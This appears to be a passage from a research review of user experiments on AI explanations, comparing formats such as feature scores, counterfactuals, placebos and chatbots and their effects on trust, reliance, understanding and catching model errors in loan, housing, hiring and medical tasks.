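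Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often this happens. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. For each, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but did not cover the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

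| Explanation | Correct about what it did cover |
|---|---|
| Map of predictions for different values of two facts | 85% |
| Overall importance of each fact | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations did not cover. They did best with counterfactuals, but still got only 39% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The map and the importance chart were the easiest to understand, both in people's own opinion and in the test, but people were significantly worse at recognising the limits of these two than the limits of the counterfactual. With the importance chart, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly saw that they couldn't.

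Some of these errors may have had little to do with the charts. One statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people would agree with this from general knowledge, even though the importance chart doesn't show the direction of an effect. The admissions quiz avoided this problem by hiding the names of some facts. Xuan and colleagues also did not measure trust in the model, so their study can't show whether people who read too much into an explanation trust the model more.

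They proposed showing people several explanations that fill each other's gaps. The sequel, *Explanation Navigator*, tested this in interviews with nine people and found that it did not work reliably. Seven of the nine assumed the facts mentioned in a counterfactual were the most important ones. When they then saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of CP-style curves side by side, they tended to stick with their favourite. Some thought a second explanation confirmed what they had misread in the first. A chatbot that answered their questions with a more suitable explanation often failed to correct the misunderstanding too, because it never told them what was wrong with their original inference.

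The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first tells people why the explanation they are viewing can't answer their question, then gives them one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support.

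## Feature scores, rules, examples, counterfactuals and dialogue compared

In experiments that directly compare explanation formats, no format has yet done best on all of stated trust, reliance and tested understanding. Few of these experiments have measured all three.

### Counterfactual ranges for house prices

An ordinary counterfactual gives one new value for each fact it changes. For a house of 120 square metres, an example might be that the model would have predicted a price €50,000 lower if the living area had been 100 square metres. A counterfactual range might give 95 to 105 square metres instead, which shows a little more of how the model behaves.

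Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether counterfactual ranges also help people more. They recruited 236 people online and assigned each to one of four groups: no explanation, SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactual ranges. The model predicted Dutch house prices from ten facts, such as garden size and year of construction. Everyone went through three stages.

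| Stage | What participants saw | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | The facts, the AI's price and any explanation | Estimate the true price | Only the range group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations |
| 20 houses | The facts | Estimate the true price and the AI's price | No significant differences |
| 30 houses | The facts, with three of the ten hidden in half of the cases | Choose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price | The range group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when all the facts were visible |

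Röber and colleagues use first-stage errors to measure how well people understood the model. But participants could see the AI's price, so anyone who copied it would have done fairly well without understanding the model. The second stage tests understanding better because people had to predict the model's output, and no format helped them do this.

The third stage measured reliance. Smaller errors improved participants' chance of winning a £50 gift card, so they had a reason to choose carefully. They tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI more often was probably sensible on average. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people who had seen ranges would also have relied less on a bad model. When three facts were hidden, all four groups chose the AI in more than half of the cases. People who know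 they lack information may let the AI decide, whatever explanations they have seen.

The paper's results are weaker than its abstract, which calls ranges clearly superior to the other explanations. On a standardised scale, ranges reduced first-stage errors by 0.164, single counterfactuals by 0.123 (p = .079) and feature scores by 0.097 (p = .163). Only the reduction from ranges was statistically significant, and the three formats did not differ significantly from one another. With about 59 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.5 or larger between two formats.

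The analysis implies that ranges multiplied a given person's odds of choosing the AI by about 54. This figure is a poor guide to how much average reliance changed, because estimates this large can arise when many participants choose the AI nearly always or nearly never.

### Text and graphics

Röber and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see the explanations as sentences, a table or a graphic. Ranges still had an advantage over no explanation when the analysis accounted for the display format.

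A 2025 experiment tested each explanation technique with both a graphical and a text display. The technique mainly affected how well people understood the explanation, while the display mainly affected how confident they were. Replacing a chart with text may therefore change users' confidence without changing their understanding. Confidence is a poor sign of understanding in any case. Xuan and colleagues found that people who understood explanations better were not reliably better at judging how confident to be in their answers.

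### Four styles for the same loan requests

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared feature attributions, rules, similar cases and counterfactuals. The 288 participants, who had little experience with loans, accepted or rejected eight loan requests after eight practice cases with feedback. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests. Each of the other four groups saw the same information plus one style of explanation. The AI had been right in 83% of those tests, but the researchers chose the eight loan requests so that it was right on only five.

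The researchers had expected feature attributions to lead to the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they set a strict significance threshold of p < .01, which neither feature attributions (p = .035) nor counterfactuals (p = .015) met. Direct comparisons between the six groups also showed no significant differences in accuracy.

Cau and Spano also ran a follow-up analysis that separated right advice from wrong. Its coefficients suggest that nearly all the benefit of counterfactuals came from helping people reject wrong recommendations. If the analysis used wrong advice as its baseline, as its terms imply, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. Cau and Spano instead conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow the AI when it was right. They had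 not planned this analysis, and only three of the eight recommendations were wrong, so the finding needs a new experiment to confirm it.

People found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than feature attributions. A designer who only asked users which explanation was clearest might have dropped the style that showed the most promise for helping them decide. The similar cases appeared in almost the same layout as the counterfactuals, a table of three other applicants with the differing facts highlighted, but they had no measurable effect on decisions. The layout alone therefore can't explain any effect the counterfactuals had.

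The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation did. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4, even though the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence cases. The two sets contained different applicants, so some of the effect may come from how obvious the cases looked.

Cau and Spano also measured "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. They expected people with a higher need for cognition to benefit more from explanations. But the two halves of the sample hardly differed in accuracy (p = .78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = .47), and both ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's recommendation, confidence or accuracy. Earlier studies had found differences with easier subjects, such as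 music and food. Cau and Spano suggest that a table of eleven unfamiliar facts may be demanding enough to hide such differences.

### Control over the explanation

The interactive interfaces in the admissions experiment improved quiz scores most, but they also let people see many more cases than the fixed ones did. People may have learned more from the extra information than from being in control. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* by making the same information available to everyone.

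Sixty-four students of technical subjects had half an hour in a laboratory to work out how a model classified cases. The model's five inputs were named only A to E, so general knowledge was no help, and only A, B and C affected the result. All participants could generate sets of ten counterfactuals for any of ten cases, as often as they liked. For the first group, the settings for generating counterfactuals stayed the same. For the second, the computer changed the settings at random. The third group used sliders to choose which inputs the counterfactuals should preferably change and which they should leave alone.

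| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Frustration score | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

The sliders led people to explore more but didn't improve their learning, and they significantly increased frustration. Students with sliders excluded about a third of the inputs from their counterfactuals, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to keep the task manageable. Students with fixed settings rated their own understanding significantly higher than those with sliders. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, but the students with fixed settings did at least as well on the test, so those with sliders may instead have underrated their own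 understanding.

With about 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.9 or larger. Scores were also high in all three groups, which left little room for improvement. Everyone could generate new counterfactuals, so the experiment tested only the effect of control over the settings, not whether interactive explanations are better than static ones. The researchers did not measure trust or reliance.

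### A dashboard against a chatbot

Some interfaces offer several explanations and let the user choose. A dashboard puts them under separate tabs, while a chatbot presents them as answers to questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared the two in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, an experiment with 306 people. Aishwarya's 2023 master's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, covers 245 of them. The other 61, added in the later paper, used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4.

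Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in seven of the ten. One group saw only the advice. The others could also look at five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a tool for changing the applicant's details, and had to open at least two for each application. One chatbot used buttons and menus, and a personalised version of it steered people towards the three facts they had named as most important in their first decision. A GPT-4 chatbot let people type any question.

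| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot with buttons | Personalised chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

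All four interfaces significantly increased agreement with the AI. They also made people much more likely to abandon a correct first answer for wrong advice, so relative self-reliance fell. The number of correct decisions did not change significantly, and every group did worse than the AI would have done alone. The GPT-4 chatbot took the most time and led to the lowest relative self-reliance, significantly lower than with the dashboard. A model newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, might explain the loan model better, but it might also make wrong recommendations more persuasive.

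According to the later paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant. In Aishwarya's analysis, average trust was 3.40 out of 5 with the dashboard and 3.41 with the button chatbot.

Whether either interface raised trust depends on the analysis. Aishwarya found trust significantly higher with each interface than without an explanation, when it was 2.87. When He and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, including their general tendency to trust automated systems, they found significantly higher ratings only for how understandable and predictable the AI was. This adjustment may have removed part of a real effect, because the researchers apparently asked about that general tendency after the tasks, when the interface could already have influenced the answers.

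The objective measure of understanding is also hard to interpret. Participants named the three facts that had mattered most in their own decision, and the researchers scored how closely these matched the SHAP ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.79 without explanations and 0.88 with the dashboard and with each of the two simpler chatbots. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot scored significantly lower than those three groups. A higher score shows that people's priorities were closer to the model's, but they may have understood the model better or just deferred to it.

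### An older comparison and a game with aliens

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short texts, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation and an eighth saw none, with about 36 people per group. Participants rated counterfactuals, similar cases and sentences naming the most relevant fact as more explainable than a table of probabilities. These ratings correlated with trust, but this does not show that the explanations caused the trust, since people who already liked the agent may have rated everything about it more highly. Unlike the dashboard and chatbots, the explanations did not change how often people followed the agent's suggestions. The researchers wrote all the explanations and improved them in pilot tests, so the results may not apply to the less polished explanations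 that software generates.

Later work shows that results can differ even within one format. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) had people play a game in which they chose plants to keep an alien creature healthy. Some players got counterfactuals from a program called UFCE, some got them from another called DiCE, and a control group got none. Both programs took the player's input into account. UFCE improved performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust, and players followed its suggestions significantly more often than those of DiCE. Of the 101 participants, only 70 completed the experiment successfully, 24 of them in the control group. If players who found the explanations unhelpful were more likely to drop out, the results would overstate how well the explanations worked.

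### Formats and outcomes

The table compares each format with no explanation. A dash means the evidence above contains no such comparison. The table omits the six loan charts because nobody in that study judged the model without a chart.

| Format | Stated trust | Reliance | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | No change (hotel reviews) | Conflicting: higher (hotel reviews); no clear change (houses) | Conflicting: better (admissions); no gain (houses) |
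| Rule | — | No clear change (loans) | — |
| Similar cases | — | Conflicting: higher (hotel reviews); no clear change (loans) | — |
| Single counterfactual | Conflicting: higher with UFCE (alien game); earlier studies disagree | No clear change (houses); perhaps less agreement with wrong advice (loans) | Conflicting: better with UFCE (alien game); no gain (houses) |
| Counterfactual range | — | Higher, but only with all facts visible (houses) | No gain (houses) |
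| Plain-language text | Higher when added to charts | — | — |
| Dashboard or chatbot with buttons | Conflicting analyses of the same data (loans) | Higher, for wrong advice too (loans) | Priorities closer to the model's (loans) |
| GPT-4 chatbot | No significant change (loans) | Higher, for wrong advice too (loans) | Priorities less close to the model's than with the dashboard (loans) |

In a short review, Röber and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found an effect of counterfactuals on trust and two that did not.

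Some of these conflicts probably come from differences between the tasks. In the alien game, players want a better outcome, and a counterfactual nearly gives them the answer. People estimating the price of a house have less use for a description of a different, cheaper house. The studies also use different measures, and someone who can name the important inputs in a quiz may still be unable to predict a price to within €50,000.

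Results also vary between users. Cau and Spano cite Wang and Yin's experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, in which feature attributions met more of the goals of a good explanation when people already knew something about the subject. In the house-price experiment, men made larger errors than women and relied on the AI less. The researchers could not explain these differences by education, age or experience with AI.

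Rankings of formats by decision accuracy also depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose people accept 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice with one format, and 80% and 30% with another. If the AI is right in five of eight cases, as in Cau and Spano's experiment, 71% of yes-or-no decisions are correct with the first format and 76% with the second. If the AI is right 83% of the time, as it was in earlier tests, the figures are 82% and 78%. Researchers often include extra wrong advice to study over-reliance, so the format that does best in such an experiment may not be the best for everyday work.

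## Whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

In most experiments that include wrong outputs, explanations have not helped people notice the mistakes, and in several they made people less likely to correct them. The main exceptions are tasks where the explanation makes the answer quick to check.

### Apartment prices with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for this research. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated what apartments had sold for, in most cases with a model's help. The model multiplied facts about an apartment by fixed weights and added up the results.

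In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. The two models predicted the same price for all but one of the test apartments, so these four groups differed almost only in how the model was presented.

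After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Two of the twelve apartments were odd. The oddest, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price for this one was far too high.

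The table shows the results for the ordinary apartments.

| Average gap | Weights shown, two facts | Weights shown, eight facts | Weights hidden, two facts | Weights hidden, eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the guess and the model's prediction (simulation error) | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Between the person's own estimate and the model's prediction (deviation) | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |

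People who saw the small, clear model were much better at predicting its output, which was a test of how well they understood it. But they did not follow their model significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with hidden weights (p = .5), although copying the model would have improved their estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions (*d* = 0.23), but this difference almost disappeared in the second experiment (*d* = 0.07).

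For the odd apartments, the researchers took a large deviation as a sign that people had noticed the mistake, though not necessarily that they knew its cause. People who could see the weights corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment significantly less than people who could not (p = .003), although the researchers had expected the visible weights to help. On the other odd apartment, which had a real selling price, people without any model made the smallest errors and people who saw the weights made the largest.

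The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, and the visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message that marked the odd apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the message, it was $1.27 million in both groups.

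Goldstein and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that the weights drew attention away from the apartment itself. The effect of the message warning that the apartment was unusual fits this explanation. But the model in the fourth experiment used only two facts, which are unlikely to overload anyone. People may also find a visible calculation convincing, and the message would weaken that effect too.

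### Offensive posts and a classifier that was nearly always wrong

The apartment experiments varied how one set of predictions was presented. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, also varied how often the model was right. They analysed responses from 286 people, who each judged whether 15 tweets were offensive and then judged them again with a classifier's prediction beside each one. The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The interface highlighted four words that had determined the prediction, four random words, or none.

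The researchers checked that the first kind of highlighting was faithful by giving the classifiers only the highlighted words. Their verdict stayed the same at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights, compared with 72% to 77% with the random ones. The next table shows stated trust as an average score out of 5 on a 19-statement questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
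|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A classifier's accuracy affected trust the most, and highlights did not raise stated trust in any of the classifiers. Random highlights significantly lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, so people do not accept just any explanation.

Participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported. With the best classifier, people abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong verdict in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none, so the group that reported the most trust was the least likely to follow a mistake. But this classifier makes only about one mistake in 15 tweets, and with some 32 people per group, these rates amount to roughly eleven, five and two people. For the other two classifiers, which made more mistakes, the rates hardly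 differed between the types of highlighting. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure of behaviour ambiguous and want further research to validate it.

The worst classifier always gave the opposite verdict to the best one, so it was exactly as predictable. Anyone who noticed could have been right 97% of the time by reversing its verdicts. Yet people rated its predictability at about 2 out of 5, compared with about 3 for the best. They seem to have judged predictability by how often they agreed with the classifier.

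### Placebo explanations

The random highlights are one kind of placebo, or empty explanation. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found that people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. But the content of the reason did matter when the request was more demanding.

Suppose loan officers follow the bank's model in 70% of cases when they see only the score, and in 80% when they also see its reasons. If a third group reads "This score takes the applicant's details into account" instead of the reasons and also follows the model in 80% of cases, the content of the reasons made no difference. A study with only the first two groups cannot rule this out. In the loan experiment with dashboards and chatbots, for example, the dashboard raised agreement with the AI, but no group saw a dashboard with empty explanations.

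Few studies vary how faithful the explanation is. Sperrle and colleagues found only two among the 21 comparative studies they reviewed. In one of these, by Eiband and colleagues, real and placebo explanations increased trust in a food recommender by about the same amount, but the study had only 30 participants and could easily have missed a difference. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes several other placebo studies, with mixed results. Pias and colleagues found that placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with a classifier. Liu found that placebo explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful and meaningless heat maps had different effects on people's confidence.

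*Beyond Satisfaction* also reports an experiment on choosing the best age to start claiming a US state pension. In ten practice cases, 189 people made a choice and then saw the right answer. One group got no explanation. A second got placebo explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third got real reasons, such as that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get higher monthly payments. In ten further cases without help, people who had read real reasons were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years after placebos and 2.9 years after no explanation. Only the difference between real reasons and placebos was significant. Satisfaction with the AI agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between the two kinds of explanation.

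This experiment shows that people learn nothing from placebo explanations, but not that placebos keep people from noticing mistakes, because the answers on screen were always correct. The type of placebo probably matters too. A placebo that restates the obvious is still true, whereas a randomly highlighted word can look like an error, which may be why random highlights reduced trust in the tweet experiment.

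### Job applicants with scores that were too low

In one experiment, explanations made little difference to people's ratings when an algorithm's score was accurate, but kept their ratings closer to the score when it was wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. About 40% of the participants had experience selecting staff. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from the algorithm. Three scores were accurate, judged by the average ratings of six graduate students. The other three were 40 percentage points too low.

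Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV listed an above-average grade. The researchers designed the charts this way so that participants could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

People noticed that something was wrong. On average, their ratings differed from the scores by 27 points when the scores were wrong and by 15 points when they were accurate. But a full correction would have taken 40 points, and people with the charts corrected the wrong scores less than people without them (*d* ≈ 0.35). The charts had no significant effect when the scores were accurate. The charts also raised self-rated understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5 but left stated trust almost unchanged, so a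 trust questionnaire would not have revealed the harm.

This comparison was exploratory. The results did not support the paper's main hypothesis about explanations, which was that they would make wrong scores more surprising. The researchers adopted this hypothesis only while writing the paper. Their preregistered plan was to test whether explanations changed the effect of accuracy on how competent the algorithm seemed. Hunsicker and colleagues report the exploratory interaction as p < .001, but their test statistic corresponds to about .007, which is still significant. There was also no placebo group. The charts may have persuaded people just by being there, or their low bars may have given people five more reasons to think poorly of the applicant.

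### Why people stay close to wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants.

One possible reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that evaluating every explanation takes effort, so people decide how far to follow the AI from a general impression of how good it is. The study in which placebos increased agreement supports this. The job-applicant experiment fits it less well, because the charts did not raise people's ratings of the algorithm's competence. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may instead have valued the attempt at openness, which the study did not measure,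 or that feeling they understood the score may have been enough.

Information overload is a more convincing explanation for the apartment results, where pointing out the odd apartments solved the problem, than for the results with a five-bar chart or a tweet with four highlighted words.

*In Search of Verifiability* offers a third account, which is that most explanations give people no way to check the model's answer. A feature attribution describes how the model reached its output, but not whether the output is correct. If a model predicts that Ines won't repay a loan because she has missed repayments before, that reason looks sensible whether or not the prediction is right. The model might also reach a correct prediction for a bad reason, such as her postcode. An officer who notices this may reject a correct score, and even an officer who avoids that error still has to judge the application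 from scratch.

### Making people decide first

If people don't think hard enough about explanations, an interface can make them think harder, an approach called cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to safety measures in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people, who saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. In one design, people made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary explanation screens, but people still followed some wrong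 suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Because the 199 people were spread over six versions of the interface, the study is better evidence for forcing designs in general than for having people decide first.

The third apartment experiment adds some support for having people decide first, since the harm from visible weights disappeared when they had already made their own estimates. But this compares experiments that also differed in other ways.

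Forcing designs also have drawbacks, and they don't always work. People over-relied least with the designs they found hardest, liked least and trusted least, so a team that chose its interface by stated trust would probably reject the most effective ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A loan officer who handles forty files a day would lose 20 minutes to a 30-second wait on each. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that the forcing designs also made people follow correct advice less often. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

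### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they made its answers much easier to check. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation, because following a highlighted path takes much less effort than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

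The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. This could explain why explanations failed to help people catch mistakes in many earlier studies. Checking a written explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so people have little reason to check it rather than accept the answer or work it out themselves.

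*In Search of Verifiability* compares 29 results from earlier studies and finds the same pattern. In all five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but also when they saw only the AI's advice and confidence score. Deciding which tasks are checkable takes some judgement, so the pattern may be less clear than it looks.

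Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts its answer in those cases and relies on herself in the rest, so she gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right. An explanation can help her check an answer without being faithful to how the AI reached it. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that there is a way out, regardless of how the program found the path.

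Some explanations let people check a model's answer only partly. For example, if the path a model highlights through a maze crosses a wall, people can tell that the path is wrong, but not whether the maze has an exit. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied on wrong answers less with partial solutions than with no explanation, and least with complete solutions.

Many decisions in this field allow no such check. An explanation cannot prove that Ines will repay a loan or that a child will be safe, because the outcome is in the future and depends partly on chance. It can still expose an error in the data, such as a missed repayment that does not appear in her file. The charts in the job-applicant experiment offered this kind of check, but people who saw them did worse. Comparing five bars with a CV may have taken about as much effort as rating the applicant without help.

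Chance also makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake. If two applicants have identical files and the model recommends lending to both, one may repay and the other default. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, an officer who approved both loans was right to follow the model in one case and wrong in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. *In Search of Verifiability* therefore proposes judging reliance by whether the model could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew at the time. To meet that standard, officers need a good idea of how accurate both they and the model are.

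## Medical predictions shown to physicians and to the public

In experiments with clinicians, explanations have raised stated trust in some cases, lowered it in others, and sometimes left it unchanged. One reason is that explanations vary in whether they use facts clinicians consider relevant. Researchers also ask about trust in different ways, and the answers may reflect little more than how accurate people think the model is.

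### Three screens for predicting a blood infection

Bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood, is common in intensive care. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, asked 47 critical-care physicians from five Israeli hospitals to use a simulated system that predicts it. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three screens. All three charted ten clinical measures over time, but the table beside the charts differed.

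| Screen | Table beside the charts |
|---|---|
| Model's inputs | Values of the ten facts that mattered most to the model, which doctors do not usually use |
| Clinical values | Current values of the measures doctors normally use, with their normal ranges |
| Clinical values, typed in | The same, but the physician first had to copy the values from the case description |

The physicians read three patient cases, asked the system for a prediction in each and said whether they agreed with it. They then answered questionnaires, on a scale from 1 to 7, about the relevance of the information, the interactivity of the screen and their trust in the system. The trust questions covered how understandable, competent and reliable the system seemed.

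Physicians' agreement with the predictions did not differ between the screens. But each physician made only three decisions, and with 15 or 16 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 1 or larger. All the predictions were accurate, so the study did not test whether any screen would help physicians reject a wrong one.

Physicians who found the information more relevant trusted the system more, as did those who found the screen more interactive (p < .001 for both). Yet the screen designed to be more interactive did not raise trust. Katzburg and colleagues suspect that copying numbers felt tedious. Physicians who liked the system may have rated it highly on all three questionnaires, so these associations are weak evidence that a more relevant or interactive screen would increase trust.

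The physicians who saw the model's inputs trusted the system less (p = .05). Katzburg and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar inputs confused them and reminded them that they were dealing with a black box. However, the screen showed these inputs in place of the usual clinical values, so the physicians may simply have lacked the information they normally use. The screen also gave only the inputs' values, so it was not a feature attribution.

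The size of the difference is also uncertain. The estimate was 2.7 points on the seven-point scale, after adjusting for how relevant each physician had found the information. The screens were designed to change how relevant the information seemed, so this estimate is not the plain difference between the groups.

### Five introductions to a skin-cancer classifier

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied people without medical training. Their preregistered experiment had 418 participants from the UK, chosen to match the UK population by sex, age and region, although 66% had a university degree. Each participant judged 15 predictions by an AI that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles.

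For each case, participants saw a photograph of the skin lesion, a melanoma score and a reliability score, both from 0 to 100. The reliability score showed how closely the case resembled those the model had learned from. A saliency map marked the areas that had most influenced the prediction, next to an expert's outline of the lesion. These cues could conflict. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 and the map largely matched the outline, but the reliability score was only 11.

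Before the task, everyone learned a common rule for spotting skin cancer by a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and changes over time. The researchers also told them in simple terms how accurate the AI was overall. The rest of the introduction differed by group. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 100, that people later gave the predictions.

| Introduction | Examples shown beforehand | Trust | Estimated accuracy |
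|---|---|---|---|
| Low information | None | 67 | 69 |
| Positive | Two confident predictions | 70 | 70 |
| Negative | Two unconfident predictions | 71 | 73 |
| Full disclosure | One of each | 71 | 72 |
| Limitations | One of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction | 73 | 75 |

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of cases. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, an unconfident one and cases with conflicting cues. The researchers drew nine more cases at random from the test data, with at least one of each kind of right and wrong answer, so the AI's performance varied from set to set.

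### Calibration as a distance

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI's performance. They used six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and measures of its performance on the 15 cases the person had seen.

Suppose a set contains six melanomas and nine harmless moles. The AI flags five of the melanomas but misses one, and it wrongly flags four of the moles, so 10 of its 15 predictions are right. A participant's average trust is 0.70.

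| Benchmark | Meaning | Value | Participant's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.03 too high |
| Precision | Share of flagged lesions that are melanomas | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0.14 too high |
| Recall | Share of melanomas that the AI flags | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.13 too low |

The same participant can be judged well calibrated, too trusting or not trusting enough, depending on the benchmark. For a patient, recall may matter most, because a missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to another examination.

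Averaging over the 15 cases also hides whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones. Someone who gave every prediction a trust rating of 67 would match the set's accuracy, but would trust the wrong predictions as much as the right ones.

### Disclosing the model's limitations

Compared with the introduction that had no examples, only the one that disclosed limitations significantly changed case-by-case ratings. It raised trust by about six points, or half a standard deviation, and accuracy estimates by about the same amount. The groups did not differ significantly on a 30-statement trust questionnaire after the task, once the analysis accounted for people's general tendency to trust AI and other prior differences.

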